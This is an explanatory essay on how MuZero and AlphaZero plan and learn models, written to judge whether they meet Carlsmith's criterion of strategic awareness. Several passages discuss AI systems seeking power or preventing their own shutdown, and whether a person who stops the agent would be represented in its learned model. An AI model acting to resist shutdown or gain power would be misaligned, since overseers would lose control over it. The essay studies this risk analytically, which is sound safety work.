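# What MuZero and AlphaZero represent: narrow learned models and the absence of self, operators and shutdown

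## AlphaZero, MuZero and the definition of strategic awareness

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules and began with random moves. MuZero followed in 2019 and reached the same strength in those three games without using the rules to look ahead. It also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. Both programs plan by working through possible continuations in a model of the game before they act, and they favour actions that lead to good results.

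Planning of this kind matters in arguments about AI risk because a system that plans well and has a broad enough model of the world might find that gaining power over people or preventing its own shutdown serves its objective. Whether a particular system could find this depends on what its model contains. AlphaZero and MuZero are well documented and play in small, closed worlds, so there is some hope of answering the question for them.

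### Reinforcement learning in chess and Ms. Pac-Man

Both programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward later. On each turn in chess, the program receives an observation and responds with an action, which is a move. The observation consists of the current board position and some of the earlier ones. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Each complete game is one episode.

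Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers a figure through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts, fits the same scheme. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions as its observation. They included the actions because an action in an Atari game does not always have a visible effect. The reward is the points scored throughout the game. Atari episodes can last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, so MuZero discounts future rewards in these games. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a point roughly 230 steps away counts about half as much as a point now. MuZero applies no discount in the board games.

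The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in a given situation. The value of a situation is the total future reward the program can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. An action can raise value without earning any reward. In chess, capturing a queen earns no reward, but it usually raises the value of the position a great deal because wins follow more often. In *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement for general readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) express value, policy and reward as three questions: how good is the current position, which action is best, and how good was the last action?

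Researchers call a program model-free if it acts on a learned policy or value alone, without looking ahead. Planning also requires a model, which takes a situation and a possible action and returns what would follow. A complete model would give the next situation and the reward exactly, but many useful models do less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) counts as a model anything that predicts what the decision procedure needs, whether or not it matches the environment in every detail. In DeepMind's example, someone who sees dark clouds needs to know that an umbrella will keep them dry, but doesn't need to predict where each raindrop will land.

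### Monte Carlo tree search

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the usual design of game-playing programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible continuations, and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Older programs, such as the one that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, tried to consider every move, since a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples moves and deliberately skips some, and it worked much better in Go.

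The method builds a tree of possible action sequences, starting from the present position. Each round, called a simulation, normally adds one new position. The program starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It chooses each move by weighing how well the move has done in earlier simulations against how highly the policy rates it and how seldom it has been tried. A neural network then supplies a value and a policy for the new position. (Earlier versions of the method estimated the value by sampling whole games.) Finally, the program averages the new value into the record of each move along the path.

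Suppose three simulations have tried a knight move, with an average value of 0.6. A fourth finds a strong reply, and the network values the resulting position at only 0.2. The average for the knight move falls to 0.5, and the next simulation is more likely to try a different move. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in Atari. It then counts how many simulations began with each possible move and favours the one with the highest count, with some randomness during training so that it keeps exploring.

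Those counts then train the network. The search usually picks better moves than the network's policy would on its own, so training pushes the policy toward the counts. Training also pushes the value toward the actual results of play. The improved network guides the next search, which yields better counts, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

### Rules supplied and rules learned

AlphaZero runs its search on a simulator that programmers wrote by hand from the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of this simulator in the search tree: computing the position that follows each move, determining which moves are legal, and detecting when a game is over and who has won. The simulator does all three exactly, so AlphaZero's network learns only how good positions are and which moves are worth searching. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement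 Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that this was enough to defeat a world-champion program in each of chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

MuZero has to learn a substitute for the simulator. Its learned model consists of three functions. The first encodes the observations as a vector of numbers called the latent state, the second predicts the reward and the next latent state after an action, and the third predicts policy and value. The search moves from one latent state to the next without setting up a board. Nothing inside the tree checks whether a move is legal, but the network quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also run past the end of a game, such as checkmate, so the designers trained the network to treat a finished game as a situation that never changes and keeps the same value.

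DeepMind described MuZero as working "without rules", but this applies only to its look-ahead. MuZero still gets from the real game the list of legal moves at the root of the search tree, along with each actual observation and reward.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move, then let it search for up to ten seconds. Its learned model still worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains from longer search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero even played the Atari games well with a single simulation, using its policy alone, so the policy had evidently absorbed some of what the search found during training.

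Both systems are now historical, but their descendants are widely used. The program in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) is built on EfficientZero V2, a 2024 version of MuZero that learns from far less play. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, which builds on UniZero (2024) and, like MuZero, searches in a learned latent model. It tackles Atari games, simulated physical control and text adventures. The Gumbel variants change how the search picks moves at the root so that a handful of simulations is still enough to improve the policy, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the AlphaZero form. In chess, volunteers maintain Leela Chess Zero, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, and the developers of Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, used a Leela network to rescore the positions on which they trained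 version 19. AlphaProof applies the approach to mathematics, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call it AlphaZero-inspired in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The nodes of its search tree are states of a proof and the moves are proof steps (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) says that its latest Gemini models, which are general-purpose, use some techniques first developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

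### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, presents the case for worry about AI as an argument with explicit premises. The worry is that AI systems might seek power over humans because power is useful for nearly any objective. Carlsmith names three properties to specify which systems the argument covers.

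The first is advanced capability. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Board games are not among them, and superhuman shogi seems unlikely to qualify.

The second, agentic planning, means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Such a planner uses a model of how actions cause outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. The system need not literally work this way inside, as long as it comes close enough that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Nor must it keep learning after training or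 have objectives that outlast the current task. Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, as agentic planners. He excludes thermostats and balls rolling downhill. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, because it is unclear how far AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its actions and takes them into account when acting.

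For programs built on tree search, this verdict barely depends on the standard being low. The tree is an explicit record of actions and predicted outcomes, and the program picks its move from that record. The case is slightly less clear when MuZero plays Atari with a single simulation, because it still plays well but acts on its policy without comparing any options. But that policy was trained to imitate searches, and MuZero still searches in ordinary play.

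The third property is strategic awareness. An agentic planner has it if the models it plans with are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and offers a rough test of two questions, which the system would ask in the first person: what extra computing power would do for it, and how an attempt to keep people from switching it off would turn out. A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer such questions about as well as humans can, and it uses those same models to make its plans. A large language model might contain excellent information about power and shutdown, but Carlsmith would not call it strategically aware unless it used that information to select its actions.

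Strategic awareness differs from situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) defines as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or deployment. A system could have situational awareness and still have no usable model of what more power would bring it.

More computation would help MuZero win at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its playing strength rises by more than 1,000 Elo rating points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional, when its time per move increases from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. But the researchers set the search time, and no move in Go can increase it. For MuZero to pass the test, its model would have to represent how winning depends on computation, and the program would have to use that in planning.

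Carlsmith states that AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because "its models are limited to the Go board". He thinks self-driving cars lack it too, though he says he has not investigated them. He gives no separate verdict on AlphaZero or MuZero. His reason for AlphaGo plainly extends to AlphaZero, whose search also uses only the rules of a board game. Later in the same work, he says he thinks the AI systems of 2021 lacked strategic awareness, were not agentic planners, or both. This would imply that MuZero lacks strategic awareness, since he has already classed it as a planner.

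That is an inference from a passing remark, and such verdicts are open to argument, but MuZero is also a harder case than AlphaGo and AlphaZero for a technical reason. People wrote the simulators for those two systems, so it is possible to check what they cover. MuZero learns its own model. Its designers attached no meaning to the latent state and left it free to represent whatever helps predict rewards, values and policies.

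## What MuZero's model is trained to predict and may leave out

MuZero's latent state can contain a fact about the game because that fact made some prediction more accurate during training, or because it was in the input and nothing removed it. Which facts training favours depends on what the model predicts, what inputs it uses, and how training scores the predictions.

### The three functions and their inputs

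Schrittwieser and colleagues write the three parts of the learned model as h, g and f.

- Representation: s₀ = h(observations), where s₀ is the first latent state.
- Dynamics: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), where aₖ is an action and rₖ the predicted reward.
- Prediction: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ), where pₖ is the policy and vₖ the value.

All three are neural networks, and g is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always produce the same result. Only h receives input from the game, while g and f work on latent states, so any information h drops is missing from the entire search. It can return at the next real move, when h encodes a new set of observations.

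In Go and shogi, h receives the last eight board positions. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised this to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, because a draw can depend on earlier moves. For example, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a single board position doesn't show how many such moves have been played.

In Atari, the input includes 32 colour screen images of 96 by 96 pixels, which contain about 885,000 numbers. The function h reduces these images and the 32 past actions to a latent state of 9,216 numbers, so some detail is probably lost. In Go, the latent state has 92,416 numbers, while the eight boards in the input have only 361 points each. If MuZero leaves something out of a Go position, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

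### The five-step unroll and the loss

MuZero learns from its own past games. In board games, it keeps the most recent million games, and in Atari the most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, along with the search result at each move. For each training example, it picks a position from this store and looks up the next five actions. The function h encodes the position as a latent state, and g applies the five actions in turn, without receiving any further boards or screens. The function f gives a policy and a value for the starting latent state and each of the five that follow. Researchers call this unrolling the model for five steps.

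Training compares each prediction with a target, marked here with a star, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ ℓʳ(rₖ, rₖ*) + ℓᵛ(vₖ, vₖ*) + ℓᵖ(pₖ, pₖ*) ] + c‖θ‖²

Each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target. For value predictions in the board games, ℓ is the squared error. The last term penalizes large network weights θ, a routine precaution against overfitting.

The reward target is whatever reward the game actually gave. Schrittwieser and colleagues omit this term in the board games, where no reward arrives before the end. The value target in a board game is the final result. In Atari, where games are much longer, it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of the value ten steps on, all discounted. (The name for completing a target with an estimate is bootstrapping.)

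The policy target for each position is the share of simulations that the search gave to each possible action. This target comes entirely from MuZero's own search, and in Atari so does part of the value target. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the search provides a stronger learning signal than model-free methods do. When they trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, it learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. A variant named MuZero Reanalyze improves the targets for stored games by searching their positions again with the latest network.

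Training adjusts all three functions together. An error at the fifth step changes both g, which produced the fifth latent state, and h, which produced the initial one. This encourages h to keep details that start to matter only several moves later. These can include details that matter well beyond five steps, because the value target reflects rewards from much further ahead.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with a board or a screen. At each step in Atari, the model is trained to predict just 20 numbers: a reward, a value, and the probabilities of 18 actions.

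### How the search uses the predictions

The search reads the same three outputs and nothing else. At each latent state in the tree, it follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability that f assigns to a, N is the number of simulations that have chosen an action from this latent state, and n(a) is how many of them chose a. The factor c stays close to 1.25 throughout an ordinary search.

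After 100 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 0.2 has a score of 1.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.5, so the search will try it almost at once. An untried action with a probability of 0.001 has a score of 0.0125, so the search will probably never try it, however good it might be.

When a simulation reaches a new latent state after l actions, g supplies the last reward and f supplies a value. The program then computes the return along the path,

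G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ

where γ is the discount, and averages it into Q for the first action. Actions further down the path get the same treatment, counting only the rewards that follow them. In the board games there are no intermediate rewards and no discount, so G is just the value at the end of the path. Nothing stops the search from going deeper than five steps, although training never checks the model's predictions that far out.

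MuZero's search would run identically from two latent states if they give the same policy and value now, and the same rewards, policies and values after every sequence of actions. One state might come from a screen with a cloud in the background and the other from a screen without it.

### Finished games and illegal moves

MuZero's search has no simulator to detect the end of a game or block illegal moves, and the way it works without one shows how loosely its model can match the rules.

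If training picks a position two moves before checkmate, the five-step unroll runs three steps past the end of the game, where there are no real positions to learn from. Training therefore treats the finished game as an absorbing state, meaning that every action leads back to it. During a search, MuZero treats checkmate like any other position and uses the value that f predicts. It has no separate output for "the game is over", so the model represents an ending only through its effect on rewards, values and policies. If a stop imposed from outside appeared in the model at all, it would appear as another ending.

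MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, by setting their probabilities to zero. Stored games therefore contain no illegal moves, and the policy targets always assign such moves a probability of zero. Training on these targets teaches the network to give illegal moves probabilities close to zero deeper in the tree as well, so the search hardly ever tries them there.

If the search tried an illegal move, the dynamics function g would still return a latent state, because it accepts any action as input. But nothing in training determines what that state should be like, so MuZero can play legal chess even if its model gives nonsense after an illegal move. It only needs to learn to ignore such moves, which it can do without learning why they are forbidden or what would follow from them.

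### Value equivalence

How far can a model depart from its environment and still be as good for planning? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer in terms of the Bellman update, the basic step in computing values. The update takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every situation. For each situation s it returns

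(T v)(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next situation when the agent follows π. Repeating the update turns any starting function into the value function of π. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

A model can meet the definition without being right in general, because the definition covers only the chosen policies and functions. As these two sets grow, fewer models qualify. In a world with ten situations, four actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers before any requirement is applied. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which requiring correct updates for four independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 200 free. With ten independent functions, the bound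 falls to zero and only the true model remains.

A model trained to predict everything can waste capacity on details that make no difference to the values, so leaving things out can be an advantage. Grimm and colleagues trained small models on simple tasks such as moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole. They trained some to predict the next situation as accurately as possible and others to give correct Bellman updates. Planning with the second kind generally worked better, especially when the models had little capacity.

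*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the idea by dropping the set of functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, in every situation. Even when the set contains all policies, many different models can qualify. If part of the situation, such as the background of an image, never affects any value, the model may give it any behaviour. Yet the best policy in any of these models is also the best in the real environment.

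A properly value-equivalent model may also misrepresent the environment. In one of their four-room experiments, Grimm and colleagues drew such a model at random and followed the best policy through it. The agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value.

Whether a model qualifies depends on the set of policies it must value correctly. Suppose a person stands in the left-hand corridor of a building and stops any agent that enters. A model that leaves out the person still gives the right value to every policy that always turns right, but it no longer qualifies once the set includes a policy that turns left.

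The result that links MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence covers only the policy that MuZero is following. To prove it, Grimm and colleagues simplified the loss by keeping the reward and value terms as squared errors, dropping the policy term, and treating the search's value estimate as equal to the network's. They also assumed that value errors are not too concentrated in a few situations. Under those assumptions, the average loss times a constant is at least as large as the model's squared error in proper value equivalence for that policy, so a loss of zero would make the error zero too.

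The guarantee of optimal planning requires much more than the simplified loss does, because the model must give correct values for all deterministic policies. A model could satisfy the simplified loss perfectly and still be wrong about a corridor that MuZero never enters. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured larger errors for policies further from the one that gathered the data. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones and training the model to predict those policies' values too, which gave a small but significant improvement across the 57 Atari games.

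The proof also barely covers the policy term, which places further requirements on the latent state. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues counted MuZero's policy outputs among the functions that its model must get right. They conjectured that this wider set of functions might explain MuZero's advantage over similar methods, while acknowledging that this leaves out many details of the algorithm.

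### A person on the screen

A small example shows when leaving something out makes the model's predictions worse. Suppose an agent's first action earns nothing and its second earns a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the value of the situation is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In half the episodes, a person is visible on the screen.

If the person changes nothing, the value is 0.9 in both cases, and the rewards and best actions are also the same. A model can therefore merge the two cases into one latent state and still predict all three correctly.

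Now suppose that the person's presence always ends the episode before the agent reaches the reward. The value is 0.9 without the person and 0 with the person. A model that merges the cases must predict one value for both. The average, 0.45, minimizes the squared error, but it is wrong by 0.45 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.45² = 0.2025. A model that tells the cases apart can reduce this error to zero.

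Training pushes them apart because the person's pixels appear only in episodes where 0.45 is too high. Any connection in the network that lowers the value in response to those pixels reduces the loss, so training strengthens it. (The loss for Atari values is a cross-entropy, which gives other numbers but the same direction of pressure.)

More generally, if the person appears in a fraction p of episodes and changes the value by Δ, merging the cases with and without the person adds an average squared error of p(1 − p)Δ². The training pressure to distinguish the two cases can therefore be strong or very weak, depending on p and Δ.

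| Effect of the person | Share of episodes with the person | Value without / with the person | Best merged value | Cost of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always ends the episode | 50% | 0.9 / 0 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Ends one episode in ten | 50% | 0.9 / 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.0020 |
| Always ends the episode | 1% | 0.9 / 0 | 0.891 | 0.0080 |

A person who ends only one episode in ten puts a hundredth as much pressure on training as a person who ends every episode. A person the agent rarely meets also has a weak effect on training, even if every meeting ruins the agent's prospects.

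The person can affect the latent state without changing the value, if their presence changes the policy. Suppose the person blocks a route on the left while an equally short route on the right stays open. When both routes are open, the agent might take either, but with the person present the search should favour the right. The value is 0.9 in both cases, but the policy targets differ, so the policy term in the loss pushes the latent states apart.

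The model can tell the cases apart without representing a person as such. If a trapdoor ended the episode at the same point, the model could use one latent state for both the person and the trapdoor, since all its predictions would be the same. The training signal reflects the consequences of the person's presence, and any internal distinction that predicts them is enough.

### When training favours encoding a fact

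Training encourages the model to encode a fact that reaches its input, varies in the training data, and affects a reward, value or policy that the model has to predict.

If the person stands behind a wall and leaves no trace on the screen, h receives the same input in both kinds of episode, so no amount of training can teach it to tell them apart. The correct prediction is 0.45, the true average given what the agent can observe. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead even when the environment is random. A value is an average, so a single latent state can encode it without listing the possible outcomes.

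Voelcker and colleagues found that when the model is stochastic, the MuZero loss also penalises spread in the predicted values. Training can therefore produce a model whose outcomes vary less than the real ones. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function, g, is deterministic.

The input can contain evidence of something that isn't directly visible. A person hidden behind a wall might cast a visible shadow, or the screen from twenty frames ago might show them walking there. What a network can infer therefore depends heavily on which inputs it receives. A chess network given only the last eight boards could not determine how close the game was to a draw under the fifty-move rule, so its value predictions would have to average over the possibilities.

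If the person is visible in every episode and always ends it, the value is always 0. The network can learn to predict 0 without using the person's pixels, because there is no other case to distinguish. In the formula, p is 1 and merging adds no error. Constant facts can still shape the network's weights. For example, the way knights move affects every value that a chess network learns, but the latent state doesn't have to record how they move, because that is the same in every training game.

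Finally, a fact that reaches the input and varies may still make no difference to the predictions, as with the person who changes nothing. Any difference must also show up in the games that MuZero plays and stores. If MuZero never turns left, a person in the left-hand corridor doesn't affect its rewards and probably has little effect on its targets.

Theory from a simpler setting supports this last condition. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study systems that change linearly with random noise and incur a cost at each step. Their method learns a latent state by predicting the total cost over the next several steps, without reconstructing its observations. One version also learns how the latent state changes by predicting future costs, much as MuZero does. With enough data, both versions find nearly optimal representations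 and controls.

The proof assumes that every part of the system's state eventually affects the cost, which lets the method infer the whole state from costs alone. If some part never affected the cost, two states that differed only in that part would produce the same costs, and the method could not distinguish them.

Even under the assumption, Tian and colleagues recover the state only up to a rotation, because rotating all the coordinates together can leave the predicted costs unchanged. They also warn that a model trained to predict just one step ahead might use different coordinates before and after the step. Predicting several steps, as MuZero does, may fix this. So a latent state can contain everything relevant to the task and still be hard to interpret.

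The three conditions describe what training pushes a network to encode, but a trained network may not match them exactly. It might fail to encode a fact that meets all three because the effect is too small, there is too little data or the value targets are too noisy. It might also encode a fact that meets neither of the last two. MuZero's objective allows the model to leave out the harmless person, but no term in the loss rewards doing so. The weight penalty discourages large weights, and limited space can crowd out useless detail, but neither specifically targets information about the person. A network that begins with random weights may pass along much of its input because training does not push it to stop.

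### Objectives that ask for more

Other learned models get much more feedback about what they observe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a loss with three main parts for the Dreamer family of agents. It trains the model to reconstruct each observation from its latent state, to predict the reward, and to predict from the past the latent state it will form after receiving the next observation. The agent then learns its policy from imagined sequences in this model.

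A model trained to reconstruct the screen would be penalised for leaving out the harmless person, because its reconstruction would be wrong. MuZero predicts at most 20 numbers at each Atari step, whereas reconstructing one of its colour frames would mean predicting 27,648. Training on reconstruction therefore favours a latent state that includes anything visible that varies, whether or not it affects the reward.

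Reconstruction has its own bias, however, because the error depends largely on how many pixels a thing changes, whatever its importance to the task. A moving background can take up much of the model's capacity, while a tiny figure that ends every episode adds little to the error. The reward term may still make the model keep the figure, but reconstruction alone gives the figure no extra weight for ending the episode. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a latent state can be good enough to predict observations and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

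*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MuZero's successor EfficientZero, argues that MuZero's training signals give the model too little to learn from when data is limited. Rewards are single numbers and often rare, and value targets are noisy because they rely on estimates. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, likewise notes that reward and value may give too little feedback for efficient learning, and lists policy targets as one way to add more.

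EfficientZero also trains g's prediction of the next latent state to be closer to h's encoding of the observation that actually came next. Each comparison covers at least a few hundred numbers, and the program makes one at each of five steps. According to *UniZero* (2024), an earlier proposal measured the mismatch as the squared distance between the two latent states, while EfficientZero compares their directions after passing both through another network.

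The extra loss had a large effect. Ye and colleagues trained the program on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, the full program averaged 1.943, compared with 0.881 without the extra loss. Removing either of the program's two other additions left the average above 1.4. An earlier study had found mixed effects from a similar loss, but only on two tasks with simple, low-dimensional inputs.

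Under this loss, the model can still leave out the harmless person, even though the next observation shows them, because the target is h's own encoding of that observation. If h drops the person from both screens, the prediction and the target can still match. As Murphy points out, self-prediction of this kind uses no extra information from the environment as feedback. The loss mainly affects g. If h does encode the person, g now has to predict what will happen to that part of the latent state, even if it has no bearing on reward.

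Kim groups EfficientZero with MuZero as a value-equivalent model, one that keeps only what matters for computing values. This description fits MuZero's objective well but is too narrow for EfficientZero, whose loss also penalises errors in parts of the latent state that don't affect any value.

Ye and colleagues also trained a separate network to redraw the screen from latent states. It could redraw the current screen whether or not the program had trained with the extra loss, so h had kept a good deal of information that MuZero's objective didn't require. The network could also recover the basic picture from the later latent states that g predicted, but only when the program had trained with the extra loss.

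## What trained MuZero models contain

MuZero's training allows the model to leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and policies, but doesn't require it to. Researchers have to examine a trained model to find out what it has kept and how accurate its predictions are. They have mostly done this with small agents in simple games, where they can compare the model's latent states and predictions with what really happens.

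### Encoded and predicted latent states

MuZero can produce a latent state for the same situation in two ways. The function h can encode the observation once it arrives, or g can predict the latent state beforehand from an earlier one and the actions in between. The original loss never compares the two. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) tested whether they match anyway. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely, and the latent state had only four numbers, few enough to plot.

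After training, h mapped the full range of positions and velocities to latent states that formed a curved surface when projected into three dimensions. The surface kept most of the original layout, with some parts stretched and others compressed. The preserved layout is not very surprising, since h received both numbers as input, but the distortion is more informative. Two situations can have almost the same position and velocity but very different values, because the car would need many moves to get from one to the other. MuZero placed such situations far apart and grouped situations that are only a few moves from each other.

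De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run twice, first by encoding every observation with h, and then by encoding only the first observation and letting g predict the later latent states. The two paths lay in different regions of the latent space and did not overlap. The same thing happened repeatedly in other experiments.

A predicted latent state can differ from the encoded one and still be good for planning. The function f might give the same value and policy for both, and the training loss depends only on these outputs. But f then has to learn to handle two regions of latent space, and what it learns about one may not carry over to the other.

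A blindfold test measured how much the drift matters. The agents saw a real observation only once every set number of steps and relied on g in between. All of them still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. Most did worse with longer gaps. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled g's predictions toward h's encodings, still succeeded with 200 steps between observations. Each setting was run only once, so the 200-step result may be partly due to luck.

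The extra loss also made MuZero learn faster on MountainCar, where reward is rare. It did not help on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward at every step. MuZero solved CartPole in about 75% of runs, while a version of AlphaZero with a perfect model solved it consistently.

### Value error on familiar and unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues measured the model's predictions directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, and 20 on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. All three environments were deterministic, so a sequence of actions from a given situation had exactly one true outcome. For a sequence of H actions, the error is

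| (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H) − (r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H) |

where r is a real reward and r̂ the reward that g predicts. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce. The formula leaves out f's value predictions, so it tests only h and g.

The first test covered the easiest case, the agent's own policy in situations the agent actually reaches. The model's error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with length. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same as the unroll lengths in training. The model was therefore inaccurate even within the range its loss covered, and it was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had gathered its data.

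To test other behaviour, they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences, and this trend seemed to become clearer as training went on.

The reason is that the loss counts errors only on action sequences that appear in the stored games. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the first with a probability of 0.95 in every situation. It will take the first action five times in a row in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of its five-step sequences, and the second action five times in a row in 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The model can therefore be badly wrong about the rare sequence with almost no effect on the loss. It might still predict the outcome correctly by generalising from similar cases, but training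 would rarely correct it if it didn't.

This makes it harder to discover anything new by planning. Jinke He and colleagues took models from early in training and used them to evaluate the same agents' later policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The later policies were better, but an agent can't find a better policy by planning if its model gives that policy the wrong value. The problem was less severe in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn much the same reward over only five steps.

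The policy partly protects the search from these errors by steering it toward actions that the agent has often taken, which have plenty of training data. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole by replacing the policy's probabilities with equal ones. The search then moved further from the agent's usual actions, and the value errors along its simulated paths increased.

They also measured the effect on play, replacing f's value predictions with random continuations inside the model so that the result would depend on h and g. With equal probabilities for all actions, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. Search guided by the learned policy beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than it did with the true rules. It never beat the policy alone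 in Breakout.

This is a harsher test than ordinary play, because random continuations contain many of the unlikely sequences that the model predicts worst. When planning used f's value predictions again, the same agents did substantially better throughout training than they did with the policy alone. Some of that improvement may come from the value predictions, so it doesn't show that h and g are accurate.

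### Redrawing boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to see which facts about the game a latent state contains, since errors in predicted reward don't show this. The decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained it together with MuZero and added its reconstruction error to the loss. The games were 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. For the three Atari games, they also added a consistency loss that pulls g's predictions toward h's encodings.

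The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. The version with the decoder reached 1,089 Elo in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku, compared with 1,000 for ordinary MuZero. It scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man (4,529 against 3,733) and slightly lower in Breakout (359 against 383) and Pong.

For positions like those from late in training, the decoder accurately redrew the stones in both board games from h's encoding. It got the general outlines of Atari screens right, but left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. The latent state may still encode the ball, which covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the decoder's error. Reconstructions were worse in all five games for positions from the start of training, which the final agent rarely reached. Some boards showed blurred stones that weren't in the original position, and some screens were missing whole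 objects.

Guei and colleagues then let g predict further ahead. Decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20. When the researchers unrolled whole games from the first move, the decoded boards still followed the real game closely. In Atari, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones over five steps, the length of the training unrolls, but not over whole episodes. Small moving objects and the score display deteriorated most.

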